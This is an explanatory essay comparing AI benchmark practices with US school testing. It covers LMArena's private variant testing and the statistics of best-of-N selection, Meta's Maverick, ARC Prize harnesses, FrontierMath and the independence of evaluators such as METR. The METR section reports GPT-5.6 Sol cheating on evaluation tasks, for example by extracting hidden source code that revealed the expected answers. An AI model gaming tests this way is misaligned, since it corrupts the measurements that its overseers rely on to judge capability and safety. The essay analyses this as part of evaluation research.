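Singh and colleagues tested how much such data could help. They gave three copies of a small Cohere model the same amount of training and varied only the share of examples that came from LMArena battles. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from LMArena visitors. An OpenAI model judged which answer was better. As a check, they gave the copies MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

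| Share of training examples from LMArena | Wins against Llama on ArenaHard | Correct answers on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, a relative gain of 112%, while the MMLU score hardly changed. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had been fitted to one test. The pattern resembles a state's scores rising sharply on its own test while its NAEP results stay flat, and the same objection applies, that the two tests may cover different content. A model can become much more helpful to people without learning more facts, and MMLU would not measure that improvement. A second set of everyday requests, from people who don't use LMArena, would have been a better check.

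### LMArena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes six of the paper's claims, but not the count of 27 Meta variants.

LMArena's first objection concerns the share of open models, which it put at 40.9% while accusing the researchers of saying 8.8%. The figures differ mostly because the lower one covers only models with a fully open-source licence and leaves out open-weight models such as Meta's Llama. In the paper's second version, the two groups together have 38.6% of the data, close to LMArena's figure.

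LMArena also denied having an unstated policy or favouring large companies. It said that it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. That is a fair point against an author team largely from Cohere, although they say they had entered no private variants before the study. But in the same reply, LMArena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone may test several variants. If the rules needed this addition, a small laboratory could have read the old version without realising that 27 entries were possible.

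LMArena objected to the training experiment on the grounds that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions with an AI judge, and that a gain there doesn't prove a gain among human voters. This is correct, so the 112% gain is not a rise in an LMArena score. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with LMArena's. But that correlation comes from ordinary models, and it might be weaker for models trained on LMArena data.

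LMArena pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, and complained that the researchers had left the margins out. The second version of the paper includes them. LMArena is right that the 17-point difference is noise, but this doesn't answer the complaint about private testing. A company that enters two identical copies and publishes the better score gains only because of that noise.

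The remaining dispute is about the size of that gain. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from LMArena's side, objects that the original simulation did not use the Bradley–Terry model. It drew scores at random from a bell curve, and the width the researchers chose for that curve determined the size of the gain. LMArena's own simulation found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and LMArena said even this would fall to zero as new votes came in. The note also argues that Singh and colleagues confused luck with real differences between variants, and that helping companies find their best model is "part of a benchmark's job".

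### How much of the gain is luck?

The size of the lucky part follows from the number of votes. Suppose that a variant meets opponents of exactly its own strength, that the site knows their scores precisely, and that voters decide independently and never declare a tie. With n votes, the variant's share of wins has a typical error of 50/√n percentage points, or about 1.6 at 1,000 votes. Near an even contest, each percentage point of wins is worth about 7 points of score. The typical error of the score is therefore

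s ≈ 347 / √n

which is 11 points at 1,000 votes and 6.3 at 3,000. Real errors are probably somewhat larger, because LMArena knows the opponents' scores only approximately and has since July 2025 given battles unequal weights.

If a company tests several identical variants, the best score will on average be some multiple of this error above their true level. The multiple is about 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for fifty. The expected gains, in points, are:

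| Identical variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 | 8 |

A company that tests 27 equally good variants, with 1,000 votes each, can expect to gain about 22 points by publishing only the best score. A real lead of 22 points would mean winning 53% of battles instead of 50%, which few users would notice. But on a leaderboard where many models are close together, 22 points can move a model up several places.

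For 50 variants and 3,000 votes, the table gives 14 points, while LMArena estimates 11. Singh and colleagues calculate 17.7 in an appendix, but their formula uses an approximation that overestimates the effect for so few variants. The two sides' estimates of the effect of luck therefore differ by only a few points, and the 100-point figure was not an estimate of luck alone.

Real variants differ. Suppose that their true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points around the company's average. This number is an assumption, since only the companies and LMArena have the scores that would show the real one. The variants' measured scores then spread out for two reasons, and the combined standard deviation at 1,000 votes is

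√(15² + 11²) ≈ 18.6

The best of 27 variants will on average score about 37 points (2.00 × 18.6) above the company's average variant. Real differences account for 65% of the variance in scores (15² out of 15² + 11²), so they also account for 65% of the expected lead, or about 24 points. The other 13 or so points are luck. If the company releases this variant and new visitors vote on it, its score should settle about 13 points lower.

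By the same method, a simulated gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a combined standard deviation of about 27 points, and a gain of 100 points from 10 variants requires about 65. A spread of 65 points is hard to believe for versions of the same model at the end of training. With 1,000 votes or more for each variant, nearly all of that spread would have to come from real differences between the variants.

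LMArena can reasonably say that the lasting 24 points are not a distortion. Suppose company A's variants average 1290 and company B's average 1300. A tests 27 variants and publishes the best, while B releases one without testing. A's model will probably start at about 1327 and settle at about 1314, still ahead of B's. A's variants were weaker on average, but voters prefer the model it released to B's. If B had known that it could test 27 variants too, its model would probably have scored higher than A's.

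### Quality or voters' taste

The lasting 24 points show that LMArena's voters really prefer the chosen variant to the company's average one, but not that it is better at what other people want. A programmer might prefer the variant that writes code with fewer errors, while a visitor who reads two answers for half a minute before voting might prefer the one with a friendlier tone.

LMArena, quoted in The Decoder, says it is "a positive thing" if testing helps models optimise for millions of people's preferences. That is a good argument if an AI company's customers resemble the site's visitors, but Singh and colleagues think they often don't. They suspect that developers are over-represented among the visitors. A sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. The site also limits the length of a request, so a law firm that wants a model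 to read long contracts won't learn much from the votes.

To find out whether the 24 points reflect general quality, somebody has to compare the chosen variant with an average one on a different test, such as programming tasks that a computer can check or requests from the people who will actually use the model. Audit tests serve the same purpose in schools. If the chosen variant also leads on the different test, it is probably better in general, but if its lead disappears, the company has selected for what LMArena's voters like. More votes on LMArena would only measure the same visitors' taste more precisely. LMArena adjusts some of its scores for the style of the answers, but it can only adjust for features that it knows about and can measure.

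Choosing the top-scoring variant can fit a model to the voters' taste even if the company never trains on the votes. For example, a company might test 27 variants that are equally accurate but differ in how chatty they are. If voters like chattiness, the chattiest variant will tend to win, and the company will release it, believing it is the best model.

### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known controversy over an LMArena score concerns a model that Meta had fitted to voters' preferences. In April 2025, Meta announced three Llama 4 models and said that an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on LMArena. The programmer Willison (2025) quotes both the announcement and LMArena's statement about the model. According to the NeurIPS abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the model ranked second. The abstract no longer names Meta and refers only to "one provider" that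 had tested 27 private variants.

People who downloaded Maverick got a different version from the experimental one on LMArena. LMArena said Meta had customised the experimental version "to optimize for human preference" and should have made this clearer. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of that model's battles for anyone to read, and added the downloadable version to the site. By 12 April the downloadable version was in 32nd place, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* noted that it ranked below models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, most of which were no longer new. A Meta executive denied that the company had manipulated its scores, Neowin reported.

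The Decoder warned that the scores of neighbouring models often differ very little, so a fall of thirty places may be less dramatic than it sounds. It also noted that the ranking put an older model, Qwen 2.5, above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which suggests that a place on LMArena is not a good guide to general usefulness.

The two rankings show that a developer can make a version of its model that LMArena's visitors like much better than the one it gives to the public. Visitors were judging two different models, so luck in private testing doesn't explain the fall. The case is closer to that of OpenAI's o3, where customers also got a different version from the one with the famous score. The rankings don't show how much Meta gained from its 27 private variants, because Meta could have trained a model to please voters without testing it on LMArena, though the votes would have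 made this easier.

### How the rules have changed

LMArena said in April 2025 that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that it would change its rules. It changed several over the next year and a half. From 15 June 2025, it publicly listed the models it had retired from battles. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of the 243 models they studied had almost stopped appearing, although the official list of retired models contained only 47. From 1 July, LMArena promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard, with the models' names, so that others could recalculate the scores.

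In its reply to the paper, LMArena had also promised to mark scores as "provisional" if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, and to remove the mark after 2,000 fresh votes. The rule it adopted that September is broader. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, the score of any model that the site tested anonymously before release is "preliminary" until the site has "enough" fresh votes. Neither that policy nor its successors specify how many votes are enough.

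They also don't specify whether the old votes continue to count, which affects the 13 lucky points in the example above. If Arena uses only new votes, the 13 points should disappear. If it pools 1,000 old votes with 2,000 new ones, about 4 of the 13 points will remain. Arena can exclude old votes, as it did in July 2026 when it recalculated several scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 using only votes since the start of that month. Arena gave no reason in the changelog.

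Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, contains a rule that might have prevented the confusion over Maverick. A developer may publish a score shortly before releasing a model, but it must release the model within two weeks and confirm in writing that it is identical to the one tested. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it has been retested.

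A later, undated version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps this rule. The table compares it with the five changes that Singh and colleagues had called urgent:

| What Singh and colleagues asked for | Arena's latest policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every variant's score, with no withdrawals | The developer may withdraw an unreleased variant, and Arena shares its results only with the developer |
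| Limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several, as far as Arena's system allows |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Arena may retire models for various reasons, with no rule on shares |
| Give more battles to models whose scores are uncertain | Public models usually have equal chances, with some adjustments |
| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

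Arena has thus accepted the request for a list. Its September 2025 sampling rule favoured models with high scores, but its current rule does not. Arena has not accepted the first two requests, which directly concern best-of-N selection, and it still gives developers the conversations from their private tests to help them improve their models.

The rules for public models are much stricter. Once Arena starts testing a model that is already public, nobody can stop the test, and Arena publishes the score at the end. Before release, a developer can withdraw a disappointing variant. Arena has a practical reason to allow this, because companies might stop bringing their unreleased models if every failed experiment became public, and the site would lose an early look at them. But it could publish the number of variants without their names or scores, and readers could then work out roughly how much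 luck to expect.

### A pupil who retakes the exam

Best-of-N selection is like letting pupils retake an exam and keep their best mark. Suppose a pupil's mark has a typical error of 30 points, and she sits the exam five times without learning anything in between. Her best mark will on average be about 35 points above her true level. If all her classmates also sit it five times, they will gain about as much, and the ranking will hardly change. If most of them don't know that they may retake it, she gets an unfair advantage. Singh and colleagues' complaint about Meta and the academic laboratories is mainly about this kind of unfair advantage.

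The comparison fits best when the variants are identical. When they differ, the company is more like a school that enters 27 pupils and advertises the top mark. That school would mislead parents, because their own child will not become the top pupil. A company, however, can give every customer its best variant, so customers do benefit from the part of the score advantage that reflects a better model. They don't benefit from the part that comes from luck or from pleasing the site's voters in ways customers don't care about.

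Retaking an exam also teaches a pupil what is on it, much as private tests give a company conversations to learn from. But an admissions office can ask the pupil for all her marks, while Arena's policy gives readers no right to ask for the scores of every variant a company tested. Readers can learn from the "preliminary" label that a model was tested anonymously, but not whether it was the only variant or the best of 27.

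## Which outside tests of AI models work as NAEP does?

Arena builds none of the models it ranks, so its leaderboard is a third-party evaluation, but it lets developers withdraw disappointing variants before their scores become public. An outside test can therefore leave a developer with many of the choices it has when it tests its own model.

NAEP leaves the states very few choices. Its design suggests six questions to ask about any outside test of an AI model:

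- Does an outsider choose the test?
- Does the outsider keep the questions from the developer?
- Does the outsider run the test?
- Do all models face the same conditions?
- Does the outsider publish the result, whatever it is?
- Can the outsider manage without the developer's money and goodwill? A tester that could lose either has a reason to be kind.

The table applies these questions to the best-known testers. The ARC Prize Foundation is a nonprofit that makes the ARC-AGI puzzles. METR, also a nonprofit, tests whether models have dangerous abilities. Artificial Analysis is a company that runs a set of benchmarks on many models and publishes a ranking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are government bodies.

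| | ARC Prize | Epoch AI | METR | Artificial Analysis | AISI and CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the test | Yes | Yes, but OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps the questions from developers | Yes, but they pass through developers' servers | Some; OpenAI has most of FrontierMath | Some | Few; it relies largely on public benchmarks | Some |
| Runs the test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
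| Same conditions for all | Yes, on its Standard harness | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Varies |
| Publishes whatever the result | Yes, by its own rules, once the model is public | Free to do so for public models | Not if a developer blocks conclusions based on its secrets | Free to do so for public models | Selected results |
| Needs nothing from developers | Accepts their donations | Does commissioned work for them | Takes no payment for tests, but needs access | Sells services to businesses, including AI companies | Public money, but needs access to unreleased models |

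All of them run their own tests, which already rules out some of the choices that developers have. None fully meets the last criterion.

### Money and access

ARC Prize's founders, François Chollet and Mike Knoop, paid for all of its work in 2024. It later announced donations from five AI laboratories towards its third benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. Under ARC Prize's testing policy, sponsors get no access to the secret questions and no special influence over the benchmarks. Staff and board members with an interest in a laboratory must stay out of decisions about testing it. A panel of three professors reviews the methods, but not each result.

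The foundation's fundraising page is harder to reconcile with that policy. ARC Prize's *Contribute to Open AI Progress* lists Google as the largest named sponsor, with $100,000, and says some donors may join advisory groups that contribute to the criteria for the next benchmarks. ARC Prize could keep both promises by excluding AI companies from those groups, but the page contains no such restriction.

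The cost of testing helps explain why a small nonprofit would take the money. ARC Prize ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in twelve settings on ARC-AGI-3, and those runs would cost about $360,000 in total at retail prices. Google's donation would have covered roughly two of the most expensive runs.

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists more than $47 million from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, so Epoch would probably survive losing one AI company as a client. But it has worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and it holds some AI and semiconductor shares. It seeks full editorial independence when it chooses partners.

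Epoch AI checked developers' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and found no significant difference for any of the leading models it checked. OpenAI had reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch measured 84.5%. The check makes gross exaggeration on GPQA unlikely, but with a standard error of 2.2 points, a developer could have added 3 or 4 points to its score without the difference being statistically significant.

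The two government institutes are closest to NAEP in their funding, because taxpayers pay for them. But they have generally tested unreleased models by agreement with the developers. They don't need that agreement for models that anyone can download. In 2025, CAISI tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on its own servers, and DeepSeek could not have stopped it by refusing access. Public funding does not remove every conflict of interest, since a US agency comparing Chinese models with American ones may have political interests of its own.

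### What a common harness protects

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score depends on how efficiently it does so compared with people. To set the human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

ARC Prize keeps the questions for its official scores secret. The questions have to pass through a developer's servers when its model takes the test, so ARC Prize requires the developer not to retain them. It calls this set "semi-private" because it cannot rule out some leakage, and it plans to release a new version of the benchmark roughly every year.

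Astra took the test with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model decides which notes to carry forward as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness adds features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's memory. They preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories instead of cutting them off. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at six levels of reasoning effort:

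| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

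OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the score as 99.9%. That is the best of six runs with the second harness. The six runs averaged 98.3%, so reporting the best one added only 1.6 points. The choice of harness mattered far more. Astra scored 34 points higher with OpenAI's memory features and no reasoning effort than it did without those features at maximum effort.

Using a common harness makes models' scores comparable. Many reports, including The Next Web's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the site's article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Sol had earned its 7.8% on the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, so about 37 of the 92 points of apparent progress came from changing the harness. Without ARC Prize's run, nobody outside OpenAI could have separated the effect of the harness from the improvement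 in the model.

OpenAI had already objected to the common harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the harness threw away Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI turned on the two memory features it uses in its own products, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

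This is a good objection, because equal conditions can be unfair if they disable something that one company's model relies on and its customers always have. ARC Prize replied that the official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. But The Decoder reported a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older, OpenAI-style interface that lacked features of the one for Anthropic's Claude. If it had, the harness was not neutral, even though it was the same for every model.

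ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of score, clearly labelled. The first is more useful to somebody comparing companies, and the second to a customer who will use Astra with OpenAI's memory features. ARC Prize runs the test on secret questions in both cases, so its 99.9% is better evidence than the same figure from OpenAI alone would have been.

Its other rules are less firm. The policy limits each run on the semi-private questions to $10,000, but all twelve of Astra's runs cost more. ARC Prize may have waived the limit for every model on this expensive benchmark, but waiving it only for famous models would undermine the equal conditions. The policy also requires ARC Prize to publish an unreleased model's result within 30 days of the model's release, so there is no deadline if the company never releases the model.

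### Three time horizons for one model

METR measures the length of programming tasks that a model can complete, based on how long each task would take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a test of over 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

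When METR (2026) gave the test to GPT-5.6 Sol, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, for instance, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In New York the teachers had bent the rules for their pupils, but here the test-taker cheated on its own, and METR had to decide how to score it:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
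|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the test can measure reliably |

The estimates differ so much because METR fits a curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer and finds the task length, or horizon, at which the curve crosses 50%. On this type of curve, the logarithm of the odds of success falls by the same amount each time the task length doubles. If an imaginary model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 55% of eight-hour tasks, the log odds fall from 1.39 to 0.20 over three doublings, or about 0.40 per doubling, and reach zero (even odds) at about 11 hours. If a more generous scoring rule raises the eight-hour success rate by 15 points, to 70%, the log odds fall by only 0.18 per doubling and reach zero at about 210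 hours, which makes the horizon eighteen times as long.

A developer could have defended any of the three figures. It might have chosen 270 hours to advertise its model, or 11.3 hours to show that the model was not dangerously capable. METR published all three and wrote that it did not consider any of them robust. That was probably more useful to readers than a single number, because it showed that the test could no longer measure this model well.

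After the outside test failed, METR still had to reach a conclusion about safety. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and on the general trend in AI progress.

OpenAI also had some power over what METR could publish. It gave METR confidential information, including the model's unedited reasoning and a version of the model without the usual restrictions. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR's informal understanding was that these teams would check only for trade secrets, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone after their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information. METR therefore warned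 the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. An earlier METR report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max carries the same notice of review and approval.

METR gave up some freedom to publish in return for access to models. In June 2025 Epoch was still weighing that trade. According to Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), it was considering testing models before release but feared that non-disclosure agreements would stop it from sharing what it learned. A tester that waits until the model is on sale can publish freely, but customers have already seen the developer's own scores by then, and the tester learns less. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that public information rarely shows whether somebody softened or withheld a negative finding, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of tests that use private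 information. Their co-authors include staff of METR and Epoch, who have direct experience of these negotiations.

### Who owned FrontierMath?

OpenAI funded FrontierMath under conditions described in Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It has the questions and solutions for 250 and gets only the questions for the other 50. Epoch may test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

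Epoch also needed permission to reveal publicly that OpenAI was involved. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 and received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced o3 that December. Many of the mathematicians who contributed problems did not know who was paying. The agreement allowed Epoch to tell them the sponsor was an AI company, and Epoch accepted that it should have done so systematically.

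OpenAI owned the test on which it reported a score of just over 25% for o3. Epoch was still finalising the 50 held-out problems after that announcement. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* quotes a reply in which Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material. Epoch also argued that AI companies benefit from having a test their models have not been trained on. A company's researchers do benefit, because they need to know whether the model is improving, but its marketing department may have other interests.

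The held-out problems make a rough check possible, because training on the known solutions should raise a model's score on the other 250 more than on these 50. But 50 problems are not many. If a model's true score is 25% on both sets and they are equally difficult, the typical error of the difference between its two scores is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 50 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 250) ≈ 6.7 percentage points

The gap would therefore have to be about 13 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Epoch could detect wholesale memorisation this way, but not a 5-point boost. According to Epoch AI, the holdout set for the harder Tier 4 problems, which OpenAI also commissioned, originally had only 20 problems.

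In 2025, Epoch AI promised to own its future benchmarks, give AI companies equal access to them, and tell contributors and the public who was paying. It acknowledged that OpenAI's special access had reduced confidence in OpenAI's FrontierMath results. But when Epoch released the corrected problems in June 2026, OpenAI still had exclusive access to a subset, and the benchmark's page now says so. Epoch's 2026 project list also includes an audit of FrontierMath's data for OpenAI.

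A newer Epoch test uses problems that nobody had solved, so developers can't train their models on leaked solutions, though they can still train them on related mathematics. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. Every model gets the same problems and a budget of $300 for each. Astra scored 3%, which corresponds to two problems.

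### New questions for an old benchmark

Even an honest outside test may not show whether an older score was inflated. If a model scores 90% on one mathematics benchmark and 60% on another, the gap may only mean that the second is harder. The closest equivalent to an audit test is a set of new questions written to match an old benchmark in content and difficulty. If a model learned the subject, it should score about the same on both, but if it memorised the old answers, it should do worse on the new questions.

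In 2024, researchers at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, had people write about 1,200 new grade-school word problems to check how models scored on an existing set, GSM8K. The new problems, called GSM1k, were matched to the old ones on features such as how many steps a solution took and how often people solved them. In the final version of the study, some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Several families of models did worse at nearly every size, but the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed little or no drop. Models that were better at reproducing the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, as one would expect if they had seen the questions in training.

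MATH-Perturb, from 2025, applied a similar idea to 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, altering each in two ways. Suppose the original problem is to find the sum of the solutions of x² − 7x + 10 = 0. A well-known rule gives the answer, 7, without solving the equation. A simple change puts in new numbers, and the rule still works. A hard change might limit the sum to solutions greater than 3. The solutions are 2 and 5, so the answer becomes 5, but a model that applies the familiar rule will still answer 7.

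OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 points lower on the hard versions than on the originals, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored about 13 points lower. These drops are larger than those on GSM1k but harder to interpret, because a problem that needs a new method may be more difficult even for a model that has memorised nothing. The simple versions are therefore the better audit test. Both studies tested models that their makers have since replaced, so they can't show how much of a 2026 model's score is inflated.

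ARC Prize can run a rougher check on current models, because it has both public and secret games. When it verifies outside developers' open-source entries, it accepts a score only if the public and secret results differ by no more than 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 or 15 on ARC-AGI-3. On ARC-AGI-3 it expects higher scores on the secret games, because the public ones are harder. But with the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and only 7.8% in the official results. Sol may have been more familiar with the public games, or the difference may be due to chance. The difference is well within the 15-point allowance, but an allowance that wide would let a good deal of score inflation through.

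Unseen questions that match no earlier benchmark can still measure what a model can do. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that the best model scored 6 out of 10 on First Proof, a set of new mathematics problems. With only ten problems, the score is a rough estimate of what that model could do in June 2026. It can't show whether the model's scores on older benchmarks were too high, because the new problems weren't written to match the difficulty of the old ones.

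## Who can require an AI developer to be tested, and who pays the tester?

METR could study GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited reasoning because OpenAI agreed to supply it, and OpenAI could have refused. American states have much less freedom to refuse NAEP. A state must let NAEP test its pupils to receive its share of the main federal grant for schools, and it can't stop the results from being published.

### What federal law requires of schools

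Congress made testing a condition of federal money instead of ordering states to test. To get a grant under Title I, the federal programme for schools with many poor children, a state must file a plan that meets the conditions in the U.S. Code. The state must test its pupils every year, give the same tests in all its public schools, and publish evidence that the tests are technically sound.

The statute also requires at least 95% of pupils to be tested, and 95% of each main group, such as pupils with disabilities. It enforces this through the pass rate, which the state calculates by dividing the number of passes by the number of pupils tested or by 95% of those who should have been tested, whichever is larger. Suppose 70 of a school's 100 pupils would pass, and the school keeps 20 of the other 30 at home. Dividing by the 80 who took the test would give a pass rate of 87.5%. Dividing by 95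 gives 73.7%, less than 4 points above the 70% the school would have had by testing everyone.

Every year the state must publish a report card with its own test results, the percentage of pupils it did not test, and its NAEP scores next to the national average. A state that did badly on NAEP must therefore publish those scores alongside the better results from its own tests.

States used to choose whether to take part in state-level NAEP, and those that took part paid the additional costs. The Congressional Research Service's *Educational Testing* explains that the No Child Left Behind Act, a 2002 school law, made the reading and mathematics tests in grades 4 and 8 compulsory for states with Title I grants and moved all the costs to the federal government. According to the eCFR's *Participation in NAEP*, a school district with Title I money must take part if selected, but parents can excuse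 their child.

Under the separate NAEP statute in the U.S. Code, a state normally reviews its NAEP results and decides whether to allow their release. For the compulsory tests, however, a state with an approved Title I plan counts as having already agreed. Without this clause, a governor could have kept a disappointing score private, much as a developer can with an unreleased model on Arena.

These powers have limits. The Secretary of Education can't tell a state which test to use or control its academic standards. If a state breaks the conditions, the statute lets the Secretary withhold the money for state administration, usually about 1% of the grant. A state that files no plan gets no grant, which is a much stronger reason to cooperate.

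The table compares these duties with the laws on AI in the European Union and the United States.

| Duty | What US law requires of states | Counterpart for AI developers in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test regularly | Yearly tests in fixed grades and subjects | The EU requires developers to evaluate their most powerful models, but fixes no particular tests |
| Test nearly everyone | 95% of pupils, with a penalty in the pass rate for missing more | None |
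| Publish the results | A yearly report card, including the share not tested | California requires summaries of tests for catastrophic risks, but not of ordinary benchmark scores |
| Take an outsider's test | NAEP, normally every second year | The European Commission may test a model, but doesn't have to |
| Let the outsider publish | Automatic for the compulsory NAEP tests | None |

### Laws that require testing, outside testing or publication

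A law can require a developer to test its own model, to let an outsider test it, or to publish the results. A developer can fulfil any one of these duties without the other two, though people often treat them as a single duty. Volkswagen, for instance, tested its diesel cars as required, but it manipulated the tests. McCaslin and colleagues cite this as a warning to the AI industry.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to test general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission's AI Office can also evaluate such a model itself if the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a serious risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and demand access to the model, including its source code. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to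 fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

No American law gives a government as much power over an AI developer's tests as the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission. But the Commission has to decide to act, while NAEP, the US national school assessment, is given on a fixed schedule whether or not anyone suspects a problem in a state. The Act also doesn't require the Commission to publish what it finds.

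Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, in addition to their own tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused. A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looked for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. Signatories send their full reports to the AI Office and publish a summary only if that helps to assess or reduce the risk.

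In the United States, California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework", a policy on how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to summarise the results of their assessments when they release a new model. They must also say how far outsiders took part in the assessments, but they don't have to involve any. The law also creates a way to report safety incidents, protects whistleblowers and sets a civil penalty that the state's Attorney General can enforce (Governor of California, 2025). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, takes the same approach.

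Illinois copied most of that template and added an audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, companies that train the largest models and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year must hire an outside auditor every year. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) wrote in July 2026 that no other American AI law required a third-party audit.

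### Does the Illinois audit check a model's scores?

The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. That section requires a developer to publish a framework covering ten topics, follow it, report its risk assessments and make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law firm Cooley (2026) says the change moves companies from documenting how they manage risk to demonstrating that their processes work as intended.

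Auditing a developer is different from retesting its model. Suppose a developer's framework promises to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The developer runs the test with its own testing software, and the model scores just below the developer's threshold for concern. An auditor can check that the test took place, that staff followed the promised procedure, and that the published summary matches the internal records. But the Act doesn't require the auditor to rerun the test or find out whether the model would have crossed the threshold with ten times the computing budget.

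The audit could still catch an invented score, because publishing one would be a false statement about catastrophic risk, but it would probably pass a weak test that the developer described honestly. The audit does not cover the mathematics and programming scores that companies use to advertise their models unless those scores bear on catastrophic risk, so the law would have done little about o3's FrontierMath score or Maverick's place on LMArena.

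The developer also controls much of what the public sees. It must publish a summary and a copy of the auditor's report within 30 days, but it may remove trade secrets and material that could endanger security. It must describe and justify what it removed as far as it can without revealing the protected information. Even the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General are entitled only to the redacted version. By contrast, a state that takes Title I money can't redact its NAEP scores.

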